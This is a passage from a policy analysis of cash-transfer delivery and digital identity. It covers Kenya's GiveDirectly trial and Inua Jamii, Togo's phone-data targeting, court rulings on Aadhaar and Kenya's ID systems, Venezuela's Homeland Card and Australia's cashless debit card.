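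| Primary school exam results | Clear improvement only with the lump sum |
| Total household consumption | No clear difference |
| Variety of food | Lower |
| Child growth | Clear improvement only with the monthly payments |
| Depression | Fell by less |
| Life satisfaction | No clear gain, while the monthly payments raised it |

On these results, lump sums look better for helping people start businesses and small regular payments look better for feeding children, though later surveys may have changed the picture. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses, but were modestly less hungry, sick and depressed than people in villages that received no payments.

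In the trial, 98–99% of the surveyed households that the researchers could find in GiveDirectly's records had received at least one payment. This is good evidence that mobile money can reach nearly everyone in a poor village once someone has enrolled them.

The GiveDirectly study is much weaker evidence about who a national scheme would leave out. Before GiveDirectly enrolled anyone, the researchers gave a mobile phone to every adult in the households they surveyed, to keep track of them. They surveyed about 30 households per village, out of an average of 52. Many recipients therefore had a free phone, which a government might not provide. GiveDirectly also had money set aside and a fixed list of recipients. Anyone who moved into a village after enrolment was ineligible, a rule that would be hard to defend in a permanent national programme.

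The trial also could not measure how paying a whole country would affect prices. It found no clear change in prices at nearby markets, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, although they registered their main outcomes in advance, which limits the scope for picking favourable results.

### Inua Jamii: late payments and dead recipients

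Kenya's own cash programme, Inua Jamii, pays Sh2,000 a month to people aged 70 and over, people with severe disabilities, and households with orphans or vulnerable children. Until January 2025 it paid through commercial banks, where a lot of the money sat idle. Odhiambo (2024), in *Audit flags idle Sh1.5bn Inua Jamii cash held by banks*, reports that the idle money earned the programme no interest, and that banks had returned Sh214 million that recipients had left uncollected for more than a year.

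Some payments also went to recipients who had died. The Eastleigh Voice's *Deceased beneficiaries still receiving payments* reports that Kenya's anti-corruption commission found withdrawals from some accounts almost three years after the recipient's death. allAfrica's *Kenya* reported in March 2025 that the commission had counted 194,000 dead recipients. That is equal to 11% of the 1.76 million people the programme had reached, and paying all 194,000 for a month would cost Sh388 million, or about $3 million.

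A separate audit for 2023/24 found both overpayments and failed payments (The Eastleigh Voice, *Gathungu flags discrepancies in spending of Sh28.7 billion for cash transfer programmes*). In February 2024 the programme overpaid 919 people by a total of Sh896,500, or just under Sh1,000 each. Another 1,719 people had more than three failed payments each, worth Sh34.8 million in all. The failures were again concentrated among a tiny share of recipients, who stood to lose an average of about Sh20,000 each, or ten months of benefits, unless the auditors counted repeated attempts at the same payment.

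The audit also found 15,243 caregivers collecting for more than one household, which the rules forbid. Some may have been stealing, while others may have been helping two frail neighbours who couldn't get to a bank, and a payment record would look the same in both cases.

The move to M-Pesa should have made collection easier for people who lived far from a bank, but a relative who knows a dead recipient's PIN can still withdraw money until someone reports the death. The move also required everyone to register again. In March 2025 the official in charge, Joseph Motari, gave people five more days to collect unclaimed money, after which, he said, "we will assume that the person does not exist". He also said that money for people who had not yet switched to M-Pesa would be safe for three months, so some of them were probably unsure which deadline applied.

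This follows the same reasoning as India's freeze on unused ration cards, but with a much shorter deadline. It could cut off an 80-year-old who has no phone or hasn't heard about the change. Motari denied reports that elderly people with old seven-digit ID numbers were having trouble enrolling, but said staff were investigating the issue.

Payments have often been late. A county official told Kenya News Agency that money due every two months sometimes took up to eight months to arrive (*Inua Jamii Cash Transfer delay worry beneficiaries*). By March 2025 the government had paid Sh16.7 billion in arrears, enough for nearly five months of payments to 1.76 million people.

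Later that year, cleaning up the list caused another delay. An internal audit had found tens of thousands of recipients who had died or no longer qualified, according to The Standard's *Audit reveals Inua Jamii paid stipends to 'dead' beneficiaries*. The ministry held back the June payment during the clean-up and later apologised, according to Citizen Digital's *Gov't disburses Ksh.4.6 billion to Inua Jamii beneficiaries after June delay*. More than 1.1 million people then received two months' money at once, according to Kenya News Agency's *Government disburses Sh4.6 billion in nationwide Inua Jamii payout*. The government could instead have paid everyone on time except the people whose eligibility it doubted. Some money would still have gone to people who had died, but over a million recipients would not have missed a monthly payment.

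Even then, not everyone seems to have been paid. Kenyans.co.ke's *Githunguri MP Gathoni Wamuchomba Flags Inua Jamii Payment Gaps* reports the MP's claim that most elderly and vulnerable people in her constituency had received nothing, though they had been paid before. She said she had a list of names, but this is one politician's account and may not reflect the rest of the country.

Payments were still irregular in 2026. The February payment began on 4 March, but the June payment began only on 3 August, according to Citizen Digital's *Government releases Ksh.2.43 billion for June Inua Jamii cash transfers* (2026). *Govt releases Sh2.4B for Inua Jamii Cash Transfer Programme* (Tongola, 2026) reports a ministry warning about a social media scam targeting recipients. People are easier to fool with a message about a payment when they expect one but don't know when it will come.

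### Togo: choosing recipients from phone records

Togo had no social registry when the pandemic began, and its last census had not collected data on wealth. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, an emergency programme that people could join by dialling a code on any mobile phone and entering their voter ID number. It first paid about 510,000 informal workers around the capital, Lomé. Women got about $22.50 a month and men about $20 for three months, and no one had to meet an official to enrol or be paid.

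Later that year, the government wanted to pay poor people in the countryside but could afford to cover only 29% of those who registered. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped to choose them, with GiveDirectly as a partner:

1. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts.
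2. Interviewers phoned 8,915 people thought to live in those cantons and asked about their households and possessions. The researchers used the answers to estimate what each person consumed per day.
3. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile money. Software turned each subscriber's records into around 1,000 statistics, such as how many people they called and how far they travelled.
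4. A machine learning model learned which statistics went with low consumption among the people interviewed. It combined many small decision trees, each of which corrected some of the errors left by the earlier ones.
5. The model estimated the consumption of every subscriber, and people in the chosen cantons who fell below a cut-off could get paid.

The programme paid more than 140,000 people this way, according to GiveDirectly. The researchers tested the method by simulating several ways of choosing 29% of people and measuring what share of the poorest 29% each one missed. A random draw would miss 71% of them.

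| Method | Share of the poorest missed, rural programme | Share missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Full registry with a detailed household survey | no data | 37% |

The phone method cut exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing recipients by where they lived. These are relative changes, so the 21% cut is a fall in the error rate from 67% to 53%. The phone method made 9–35% more exclusion errors than a full social registry would have, depending on how much the registry recorded about each household, but Togo had no such registry.

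The phone method was better than the options Togo had, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, its precision fell by 10–14%, which removed most of its advantage over choosing people by where they lived. A registry also becomes less accurate as it ages, so its 37% is a best case.

The table covers only people with phones. In rural Togo, 71% of men and 33% of women had one. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly reject women more often than men, but their test included only phone users, so it left out most rural women.

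Registration also excluded many people. About 40% of voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The model then selected 47% of the poorest. If these chances were independent, out of every 100 poor voters, 40 would have tried, 29 would have registered and 14 would have been selected. Making the payment universal would remove the selection step, but the same phone menu would still reach only 29 people in 100 unless more tried to register. Some people probably didn't try because they had never heard of the programme or doubted that they would qualify.

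### A harder test in Bangladesh

The method did worse in a later trial. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, 2025) worked with GiveDirectly on a programme for the poorest 21% of households in Cox's Bazar, a district in southern Bangladesh. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and compared three ways of finding the poorest. Phone records found 32% of them, meetings of local residents found 26%, and a household survey scored by a statistical model found 52%. A random draw would have found 21%.

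GiveDirectly's summary of the pilot claims that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods", but there was a gap of 20 percentage points between them. Further down the same page, GiveDirectly correctly describes the survey method as more accurate, though slower and more expensive.

Cost is the best argument for using phone records. Suppose a government has to survey a million households at $5 each. The survey would use half of a $10 million budget, so a cheaper but less accurate method could leave the poor better off. It would use only 1% of a $500 million budget. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social programmes. A global AI dividend that started small, in the poorest countries, might be one of them.

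Among Bangladeshi households with phones, the model was also more likely to select those that made fewer calls and sent fewer texts. If people worked this out, some would stop phoning their relatives to look poor. Others would lose a payment because they called a sick parent every day, and officials would find it hard to explain the decision to them.

### What the records reveal

Phone companies' records can reveal a great deal about people without including what they say. For each call, the Togolese data listed both numbers, the time, the length and the cell tower. For each mobile money transfer, they listed the sender, the amount and, if it went to another person, the recipient. The tower a phone uses at night shows roughly where its owner sleeps. Transfer records can show that a son in the city supports his mother, or that someone sends money to an opposition party. The model's output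 is also sensitive because it is an estimate of how poor someone is, made without asking them.

The researchers replaced each phone number with a code before analysing the data. This helps, but Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can often still identify some people in such datasets. Someone who knows where a neighbour was on a few evenings may be able to find the matching record and see where else the neighbour went.

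Consent in Togo was also limited. People in the phone survey agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records, but the model then scored every active subscriber, about 5.8 million people, or around 40 for each person the programme paid. In Bangladesh the researchers used records only from households that had agreed, and the phone companies' own staff ran the code, so the researchers never saw the raw data. This design is clearly better, but it would be harder to keep in a national programme, which would have to ask everyone for permission or leave out those who refused.

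Kenyan authorities' access to phone data is disputed. In 2017 the campaign group Privacy International, which had interviewed Kenyan security officers, reported that the national intelligence service could tap phone networks directly, without the companies necessarily knowing. Safaricom denied any such arrangement. In October 2024 the newspaper Nation reported that Safaricom had for years given security agencies nearly unrestricted access to call and location records, which police used to track suspects. Safaricom replied that it shares customer data only when a court order requires it.

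Both reports are mainly about calls and locations, and much less is publicly known about how often the state looks at M-Pesa records. The tax authority has an obvious interest in those records. In 2025 the government proposed removing a legal bar on the authority demanding customers' personal data from businesses, but members of parliament rejected the change. The bar is an ordinary law, so a later parliament could remove it after most of the country has come to depend on phone payments.

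## What courts demanded of national ID systems in India and Kenya

In 2018 India's Supreme Court let the government require Aadhaar, its biometric ID, for welfare but stopped private companies from demanding it. Kenya's High Court halted a new national biometric ID in 2020 because the government had no adequate rules for it, and ruled against it again in 2021 because officials had skipped a privacy study. Both governments already held data on millions of people by the time the courts ruled.

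### Five tests for Aadhaar

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012. The government argued that Indians had no constitutional right to privacy, but nine Supreme Court judges ruled in 2017 that they did. The right has limits, so five of the court's judges then had to decide whether Aadhaar violated it. In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), they upheld most of the system by four to one. A. K. Sikri wrote the majority opinion, Ashok Bhushan wrote separately but mostly agreed, and D. Y. Chandrachud dissented.

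A government that limits privacy needs a legitimate aim and a law that allows the limit. The measure must help achieve that aim, there must be no gentler measure that would work equally well, and the harm to people's rights must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

India's government began enrolling people in 2010, but parliament did not pass the Aadhaar Act until 2016, so officials and contractors collected fingerprints for more than five years without a statute authorising it. The Supreme Court majority accepted a clause in the Act that approved those enrolments retroactively, partly because enrolling everyone again would have been a heavy burden. This was practical, but it gives governments an incentive to start enrolling people before parliament has approved it.

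Parliament had also passed the Act as a money bill, which the upper house can delay but not block. The majority allowed this because the Act's main purpose was to direct welfare spending. Chandrachud thought the whole Act was invalid because a money bill can contain only financial provisions, and this one also set up an agency and created criminal offences.

Nobody seriously disputed the aim of getting benefits to the people entitled to them, but it was harder to settle whether Aadhaar would help. The majority pointed to fake and duplicate ration cards. The petitioners argued that most losses came from dealers handing over too little and from ineligible people receiving benefits, and that fingerprints could stop neither. They also disputed the government's claimed savings from removing ration cards, because states had deleted many of those cards before linking them to Aadhaar.

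The Jharkhand trial later supported the petitioners' argument about rations, but Andhra Pradesh's smartcards had already shown that fingerprint checks could reduce theft from wages and pensions. The majority's answer is defensible because the test requires only a reasonable connection between the measure and its aim.

The majority's reasoning is much weaker on whether a less intrusive method would have worked. The majority wrote that the petitioners "could not suggest any such method", but the same judgment records that they proposed voter cards and ration cards as proof of identity, and food coupons, text alerts and public audits as ways to reduce theft. The best defence of the majority is that none of these would catch someone who had registered twice under different names, while matching fingerprints at enrolment can. That is a reason to compare fingerprints once, at enrolment, but it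 doesn't explain why people should have to scan a finger every time they collect grain.

The majority may have underestimated how often people had to verify their identity. It stated that most benefits required verification only once and a few required it once a year, but Jharkhand's ration shops were checking fingerprints every time a family collected its food.

On the final test, the government's lawyers argued that people could not reasonably expect privacy for fingerprints they already gave to phones and passport offices. The judges rejected this because here the state was collecting and storing the data. They then weighed privacy against the right to food, and found that Aadhaar intruded only slightly on privacy while doing a lot to secure the right to food. That trade-off exists only if Aadhaar gets people more food. In the first phase of Jharkhand's reform, families gave their fingerprints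 and received no more grain than before.

The majority also dismissed evidence that Aadhaar excluded people. The agency that runs it, UIDAI, put its biometric accuracy at 99.76%, and the judges reasoned that shelving the project would make 99.76% of recipients suffer. But people had collected rations with paper cards before Aadhaar, and most could have done so again. If the other 0.24% all lost their rations, that would be 1.9 million of the 800 million recipients.

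The petitioners cited a government economic survey that reported much worse authentication failure rates, as high as 49% in Jharkhand. That can't be the share of people who went without food, because families in the trial whose cards were linked received about as much grain as before. Many people presumably succeeded on a later try. Neither percentage shows how many entitled people went home with nothing, which the judges needed to know.

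Two parts of the ruling protect people whose authentication fails. The majority ordered that no child should lose a welfare benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number, and Bhushan wrote that nothing in the Act allows officials to refuse someone because a scan failed. These protections depend on local officials knowing about them and having another way to pay. Eight years later, on 16 November 2026, the court threatened the government and UIDAI with contempt proceedings over authentication that blind people and those with low vision still could not use (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*).

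### Why a ration shop can demand Aadhaar and a phone company cannot

Section 57 of the Act let companies check people against Aadhaar if a contract provided for it. The majority struck this out because a contract is not a law, and because the provision would let companies exploit people's biometric data for profit. The judges also cancelled the 2017 government circular that required phone companies to verify every mobile number, because a circular is not a law either. Airtel had used those checks to open the bank accounts that customers didn't know about. The judges ended compulsory linking of bank accounts to Aadhaar too. According to Lawful Legal, an Indian legal website, they thought it disproportionate to treat every citizen as a potential money launderer.

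The majority treated welfare differently because parliament had authorised the checks and poor people stood to gain from them. But the judges told the government to apply the word "benefit" only to welfare schemes that the central government pays for and aims at a particular deprived group. This excludes a retired civil servant's pension, because the civil servant earned it.

An AI dividend might not count as a benefit under this definition. It would go to everyone, and if people received it as part-owners of AI companies, it would be more like the civil servant's pension than subsidised rice. The reasoning that let India require Aadhaar for rations therefore doesn't clearly extend to a universal dividend. A government could still pass a separate law requiring ID, and the same judges let India require Aadhaar numbers from taxpayers under its income tax act.

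The ruling also limited how long UIDAI could store authentication records. The agency had been allowed to keep them for six months and then archive them for five more years. The majority saw no reason for the archive and ordered deletion after six months, unless a court needed the records. If a widow scans her finger once a month for rations and once a month for a pension, the limit cuts her stored history from as many as 132 records to about 12. The judges also told the government to narrow its rules on storing metadata (information about each check) and urged it to pass a data protection law, as India Legal's *Aadhaar verdict* explains.

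### How one number joins separate records

Chandrachud would have struck down the entire Act. He warned that an Aadhaar number entered in every database becomes "a bridge across" separate stores of information, allowing anyone with access to reconstruct a person's life.

Suppose a hospital and a food department each keep a list of a million people. A program that matches the lists by name and address may have to compare up to a trillion pairs, and it will sometimes confuse two people, as Telangana's software did when it wrongly listed a stranger's car as Syed Ali's. If both lists contain Aadhaar numbers, the program needs only a million exact look-ups and will make far fewer mistakes. A shared number might therefore have saved Syed Ali's family from losing its rations, but it also makes it much easier for an official to see a family's food, illnesses and savings on one screen.

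Each authentication leaves a record too. When someone presses a finger on a scanner, the machine sends UIDAI the person's Aadhaar number and encrypted fingerprint, along with codes identifying the machine and the agency requesting the check. UIDAI replies yes or no and logs the transaction.

The majority answered fears of surveillance by saying that the central database holds very little. It has no information on religion, caste, income or medical history. UIDAI does not receive the purpose of an identity check, or the GPS position or internet address of the machine used, and the law forbids merging the separate databases. These limits offer real protection, because someone who stole the central database would not learn from it who had been to a cancer clinic.

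But the machine's code can reveal a location. A ration shop's scanner normally stays in the shop, and the food department has a list of which shop has which machine. Anyone with that list and the log could work out where a person was and when. The agency's code often reveals the purpose too, because a check requested by a food department is almost certainly about food. A bank's code would reveal less, since the customer might be opening an account or withdrawing cash.

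A bigger weakness in the majority's answer is that the sensitive records have always been outside the central database, in hospitals, banks and welfare departments, and the shared number makes them easy to join. Even if UIDAI deleted its log every night, this would still be possible. The ban on merging helps only while parliament keeps it and officials obey it. Telangana joined its databases even without a common number, and US officials have reused tax data for immigration enforcement. These examples make Chandrachud's concern about what a government could do with Aadhaar reasonable, though they don't prove that anyone has used it to follow people.

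Chandrachud also argued that people's rights "cannot be made to depend on algorithms or probabilities". Taken literally, this would rule out almost any ID system, since even paper systems fail when clerks make mistakes or people lose their cards. It is more convincing as an argument that nobody should be denied payment solely because a match failed.

Chandrachud also had practical objections to UIDAI, which handled complaints about its own work and licensed its deduplication software from a foreign company without having the source code. He would have frozen the existing data for a year and then destroyed it unless parliament had passed a law that met his objections.

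### What later laws gave back

The majority had objected to private companies' use of Aadhaar partly because no law supported it, so parliament could address that objection by passing one. The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act of 2019 authorized use by banks and phone companies and adopted some of the judges' protections.

| | What the majority wanted in 2018 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Checks by private companies | None based only on a contract | The 2019 act let banks and phone companies offer Aadhaar checks as one option; rules issued in January 2025 let other firms apply for permission |
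| Releasing data for national security | A decision by someone above the rank of joint secretary, preferably with a judge | The 2019 act requires a more senior civil servant, but no judge |
| Criminal complaints | Victims should be able to file them, not only UIDAI | The 2019 act allows this |
| Children | A chance to leave Aadhaar on becoming adults | The 2019 act gives them six months after turning 18 |

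Companies must still accept other forms of ID, so customers can legally refuse an Aadhaar check. That right is less useful if checking another form of ID takes a week instead of the minute needed for a fingerprint check.

In 2023 India passed the data protection law that the judges had asked for, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, and it issued detailed rules in November 2025. The Act gives people new rights over their data but does less to restrain the state. When providing subsidies and benefits, agencies can reuse some records that the government already holds, and the government can exempt agencies from the Act on grounds such as security and public order. Compulsory Aadhaar checks have also spread to more benefits, including the cooking-gas subsidy in October 2026.

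### Kenya: rules before rollout

Kenya's parliament approved a central biometric database in 2018, in a bill that made small changes to many unrelated laws. The government launched the system, called Huduma Namba, in January 2019. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Nubian Rights Forum et al. v. the Honourable Attorney General of Kenya*, a summary from the challengers' side, warned that the system could leave millions of residents without an ID and shut them out of public services.

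In *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), the High Court of Kenya stopped the rollout of the biometric ID system until the government had adequate laws and regulations for it (Cullen, 2020, *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*). The judges did not reject the idea of a central database. They accepted that people without papers might be excluded, but treated this as a problem to solve through the new rules.

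The 2018 law had also allowed officials to collect DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. The judges found both "intrusive and unnecessary" for identifying someone, according to a later ruling published by Kenya Law (2021), the country's official law reporter. DNA can reveal family relationships and disease risks, which officials don't need to know to issue an ID card.

The government responded by announcing that it had started issuing the numbers, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*, and the Nubian Rights Forum appealed. By September 2021, officials said they had issued more than 10 million cards and spent Sh10 billion, or about $90 million. The same amount would have funded Inua Jamii, Kenya's cash programme, for nearly three months at its later size.

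In October 2021 the court ruled the rollout of Kenya's digital ID illegal (Biometric Update, *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed*). Yash Pal Ghai, a legal scholar, had argued that officials broke the Data Protection Act of 2019 by not first carrying out a data protection impact assessment. Such an assessment sets out what data an organisation will collect and why, what could go wrong and how to prevent it. The judge applied this requirement even though the government had collected much of the data before the Act existed.

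India's judges had been more lenient about work done before there was a law. Kenya's approach gives officials a stronger reason to assess a system before they spend money on it. But the quality of an assessment depends on the people who write it. A government can list the risks to people without papers, promise to address them, and start enrolling everyone else.

### Maisha Namba

Kenya launched its next attempt, Maisha Namba, in 2023. It gives each person one number for life, a card with a chip, a digital ID and an entry in a national population register. In December 2023 the High Court halted it because the government had again failed to complete a data protection assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*.

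Kenya stopped printing national ID cards during the halt, and by the time the court lifted the order in February 2024, 600,000 people were waiting for a new or replacement card (Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*). An 18-year-old without a card could not register a SIM card or open an M-Pesa wallet. The government could have avoided this by continuing to print the old cards during the dispute.

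Another judge, Lawrence Mugambi, stopped the programme again in July 2024. According to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*, he reasoned that the damage would be hard to undo if the system was later found unconstitutional. The court set that order aside in August, but the constitutional case continued (Biometric Update's *Kenya’s digital ID delivery back on, court sets aside latest injunction*).

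Mugambi began hearing the full case in spring 2025, and no final judgment seems to have followed. The rollout has continued. Kenya produced more than 1.5 million national ID cards between January and May 2026 (Ibrahim, 2026, *1.5 million ID cards produced as government digitises 42 million records*). The total for Maisha cards was 1.7 million in July (Diarra, 2026, *Kenya’s Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*). Neither figure shows how many people officials turned away.

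### Kenyans who have to prove they are Kenyan

The people most at risk often had trouble getting an ID long before biometrics. Nubians in Kenya are descended from Sudanese soldiers who came with the British army more than a century ago. Most Kenyans can apply for a card at 18 with a birth certificate and a parent's ID. Nubians, Kenyan Somalis and some other communities have also had to convince a vetting committee of officials and elders that they are Kenyan, sometimes by producing their grandparents' documents. If they are refused, their children will also find it harder to prove their nationality.

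Maisha Namba relies on these older documents. One expert witness told Mugambi that "People require an existing form of an ID to enrol". The challengers' witnesses estimated that discrimination in the ID system affects about 5 million people, according to Namati's *Kenyan Citizens Who Struggle to Obtain IDs Still Blocked from Enrolling*. That would be roughly one Kenyan in eleven, which is compatible with nearly every household having mobile money, because a family needs only one member with an ID to open an account.

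President William Ruto announced an end to the extra vetting in northern border counties in February 2025. Many Nubians live outside those counties, in Nairobi, and two months later the challengers were still asking the court to end vetting everywhere.

India avoided much of this problem by giving Aadhaar numbers to residents, so people don't have to prove their nationality to enrol. Even so, India has had difficulty keeping citizenship out of the system. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the central and state governments to respond to a petition to stop the use of Aadhaar as proof of citizenship, address or date of birth (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Seeks Centre, States' Response On Plea Against Using Aadhaar Card*). If an AI dividend went to "every citizen", as OpenAI puts it, someone would have to decide which applicants were citizens, as in Kenya. Paying residents instead would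 require proof of where people live, which is usually easier to provide.

Some Kenyans can't get an ID because of an accurate record that they once registered as refugees. During droughts, some Kenyan Somalis who lived near refugee camps registered to get food and medical care. Others were small children when their parents registered them. When they apply for a Kenyan ID as adults, their fingerprints match the refugee register, and officials refuse them as foreigners. Haki na Sheria, the rights group whose case stopped Maisha Namba in July 2024, has estimated that this affects about 40,000 people.

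These applicants really are the people listed in the refugee register, so a better scanner would not help them. The error is treating an old request for food as proof that someone is not Kenyan. To get an ID, they need an official who can consider other evidence and has the authority to remove them from the register.

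## Payments used to steer votes and spending: Venezuela and Australia

Chandrachud, the dissenting judge in India, worried about what a government could do once a single number linked people's records. Venezuela's ruling party used such a system to check whether welfare recipients had voted. Australia's government used a bank card to control what some recipients could buy.

### Venezuela's Homeland Card

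Nicolás Maduro's government launched the Carnet de la Patria, or Homeland Card, at the end of 2016 with technology from the Chinese company ZTE. According to Axios' *Votes for butter* (2018), the card held each holder's economic status, benefits and participation in elections, and about half of Venezuela's 30 million people had one by March 2018. A code on the card identifies its holder in the Patria System, a website and set of apps that handle cash bonuses, subsidised fuel and other benefits.

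Venezuela's Patria System collects far more data than it needs to pay someone. According to *Watch the Watchers* (2026), a report by the DFRLab research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, the system records users' relatives, the health workers who treated them, the people they lend their cars to and the other party to each bank transfer. To stay eligible, users have to keep their details current and answer surveys about their income and shopping. People who have never registered can still appear in the system if a relative lists them. The website is registered to the ruling party, the PSUV, rather than to a government agency.

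For many families, the most important benefit was a box of subsidised food from the CLAP programme. Rodríguez (2024), in *How Clientelism Works*, puts the subsidy at $854 million in 2021. If about 8 million households shared it, each got roughly $107 a year, or $9 a month. That is about a tenth of the monthly payment under the Sanders bill, but Venezuela's economy had collapsed and many families had little else.

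Accounts differ on whether people needed the card to get the food. According to *Applications*, a 2026 review by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), they did. Rodríguez writes that the programme encouraged families to register but did not require it. Practice may well have varied, because neighbourhood committees hand out the boxes. Pro-government organisations appoint most committee members. Each distributor serves no more than about 15 families, and so would often know who had gone to an opposition rally without looking at a database.

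### What happened at the red points

On election days the PSUV set up kiosks called red points near polling stations. Staff scanned voters' cards or typed in their ID numbers, which gave the party a running list of who had come. Party workers then contacted welfare recipients who had not. DFRLab reports that voters might later receive a one-off bonus and that people who stayed home might lose benefits.

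A man named Daniel told the Miami Herald that organisers noticed he hadn't scanned his card and came to his house to fetch him. He went to the polling station, let the time run out on the voting machine so that it voided his ballot, and then told the people at the red point that he had voted. His story shows that the party could closely track whether a person turned up, but the scan couldn't show what he did in the booth.

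Many voters were unsure of that. A rumour spread in 2018 that the code on the card could reveal their choice, which DFRLab says is technically impossible. *Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela’s Elections* (Penfold, 2018) describes accounts of voters having to leave their cards at the red point and collect them after voting. Those voters could reasonably wonder whether the party was checking other things too.

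There is good evidence that the party tracked turnout and linked it to benefits. Caracas Chronicles' *No Food for You… If You Don't Vote for Us* (2018) quotes a report that journalists watched this happen in Caracas and the state of Zulia in December 2017. At a rally in 2018, Maduro told voters "You give, I give" and said he was thinking of a prize for people who voted with the card. He later backed away from the prize, which would have broken Venezuelan law. A food committee member told a campaign group that the committee favoured Maduro's supporters when food was short, and that this was only fair. The official who ran the programme called accusations of political bias "a complete lie".

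The evidence that people lost food for failing to vote is much weaker. It consists mostly of individual accounts, and Penfold acknowledges that nobody could confirm on a wide scale the reports that people had to vote to renew their cards. But the threat could still work, because a mother who believes she might lose her food box if she doesn't vote has a reason to vote even if the party never takes a box from anyone.

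### Did the pressure change votes?

Penfold thinks payments steered votes in Venezuela, and points to the regional elections of October 2017. The government won 18 of 23 states with 54% of the vote during a severe economic crisis, although opinion polls had favoured the opposition in many places. Turnout in some cities was 10–15% higher than in the previous regional elections.

The polling figures in the same study are less dramatic. Among people registered for the food programme, 63% said they had voted, while official national turnout was 61.1%. Of the registered people who voted, 60% chose the government, 6 percentage points more than among voters overall. These small gaps don't demonstrate a large effect, but they don't rule one out, because poor people might have voted less without the pressure. Penfold also considers ballot stuffing and a demoralised opposition as explanations, and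 the card spread while the government was jailing opposition leaders and banning parties.

Even a finding that the government's supporters got more food would not prove that the government favoured them, because supporters may be keener to sign up for their own party's programme. Rodríguez avoided this problem by studying an unexpected election. In November 2021 the opposition appeared to have won the governorship of Barinas, the home state of the late president Hugo Chávez, but the Supreme Court annulled the vote and ordered another for 9 January 2022. Rodríguez compared food deliveries in Barinas with those in neighbouring Apure, which had no second election.

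People in Barinas became more likely to receive food boxes than people in Apure. The increase was larger for moderate opposition supporters and people who backed smaller parties than for the government's own voters. So the government was using food to win people over as well as to reward loyalty, but it still lost the election by 14 percentage points.

Maduro also lost the July 2024 presidential election, according to tally sheets that the opposition collected from polling stations, but he stayed in power. The system covered most adults but had not won him enough votes. The secret ballot seems to have protected people's choice of candidate better than their freedom not to vote.

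### The system after Maduro

US forces removed Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The Patria System is still running. In *Venezuela's Digital Repression and Surveillance System*, a fact sheet for the US Congress, Puyosa and Azpúrua (2026) count about 20 million registered users, roughly 90% of adults. They report that people must still register to get welfare, and warn that the current authorities could use the surveillance system as Maduro did. Their evidence is mainly about what the system can still do, and less about how Rodríguez has used it.

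After two earthquakes on 24 June, the government used Patria to ask people whether their relatives were hurt and how badly their homes were damaged, and began paying an emergency bonus, according to Lugo's report for state radio, *Sistema Patria habilita registro especial y Bono de Contingencia 2026* (2026). This is a sensible use of a national payment system. Puyosa and Azpúrua object that the state was collecting this data in the first 48 hours, when it had sent very little rescue help. In August a legislator, David Uzcátegui, demanded that the government abolish Patria and pay workers and pensioners through ordinary banks, according to Confirmado's *David Uzcátegui exige eliminar el Sistema Patria y transferir los pagos* (2026).

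Irregular delivery can leave even a nearly universal benefit open to political use, though supporters of universal payments often argue that paying everyone makes this hard. Venezuela's food boxes reached 81.7% of households in 2025, including 63% of households that were not poor, according to the EUAA. But in 2022 about half the population got them irregularly. When boxes are often late, a family that misses one can't tell whether the committee is punishing it or the truck has broken down. A dividend of a fixed amount, paid on a fixed date, would make that uncertainty much harder for officials to exploit.

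### Australia's cashless debit card

Australia's government wanted instead to reduce the harm from alcohol, drugs and gambling in places where many people lived on benefits. In March 2016 it began a trial of the cashless debit card in Ceduna, a small town in South Australia, and later extended the card to other regions. About 17,000 people were using it by 2022.

In the original trial areas, the government put 80% of a recipient's regular payments on the card and the other 20% in an ordinary bank account, from which they could withdraw or spend freely. Recipients could use the card at most shops that took Visa debit cards, but not to buy alcohol, gamble or withdraw cash. The card was compulsory for most working-age people on benefits in these areas and voluntary for people on the age pension.

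The restrictions relied partly on the codes that card networks use to classify businesses, which allowed payments to liquor stores to be blocked. Blocking a supermarket that also sold wine would have stopped people from buying food there, so these shops had to refuse the card for alcohol themselves or install tills that could identify it.

The card was meant to stop some people from buying too much alcohol, but by limiting cash it made it harder for everyone on it to buy cheap goods sold for cash. A family would have needed more than a fortnight's unrestricted money to buy a second-hand fridge from a neighbour for A$200. Parents also needed coins for school events and markets.

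### What the Australian evaluations found

The government hired the consultancy ORIMA Research to evaluate the first trial. In its 2017 report, 41% of participants who drank said they were drinking less often, and 48% of gamblers said they were gambling less. The government cited these results as evidence of success. But 32% of participants said the card had made their lives worse, compared with 23% who said it had made them better.

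The figures on drinking and gambling were self-reported. People who depend on government benefits may not want to tell a government contractor that they still drink heavily. People also cut down for other reasons, and a survey of cardholders alone can't separate the card's effect from those reasons.

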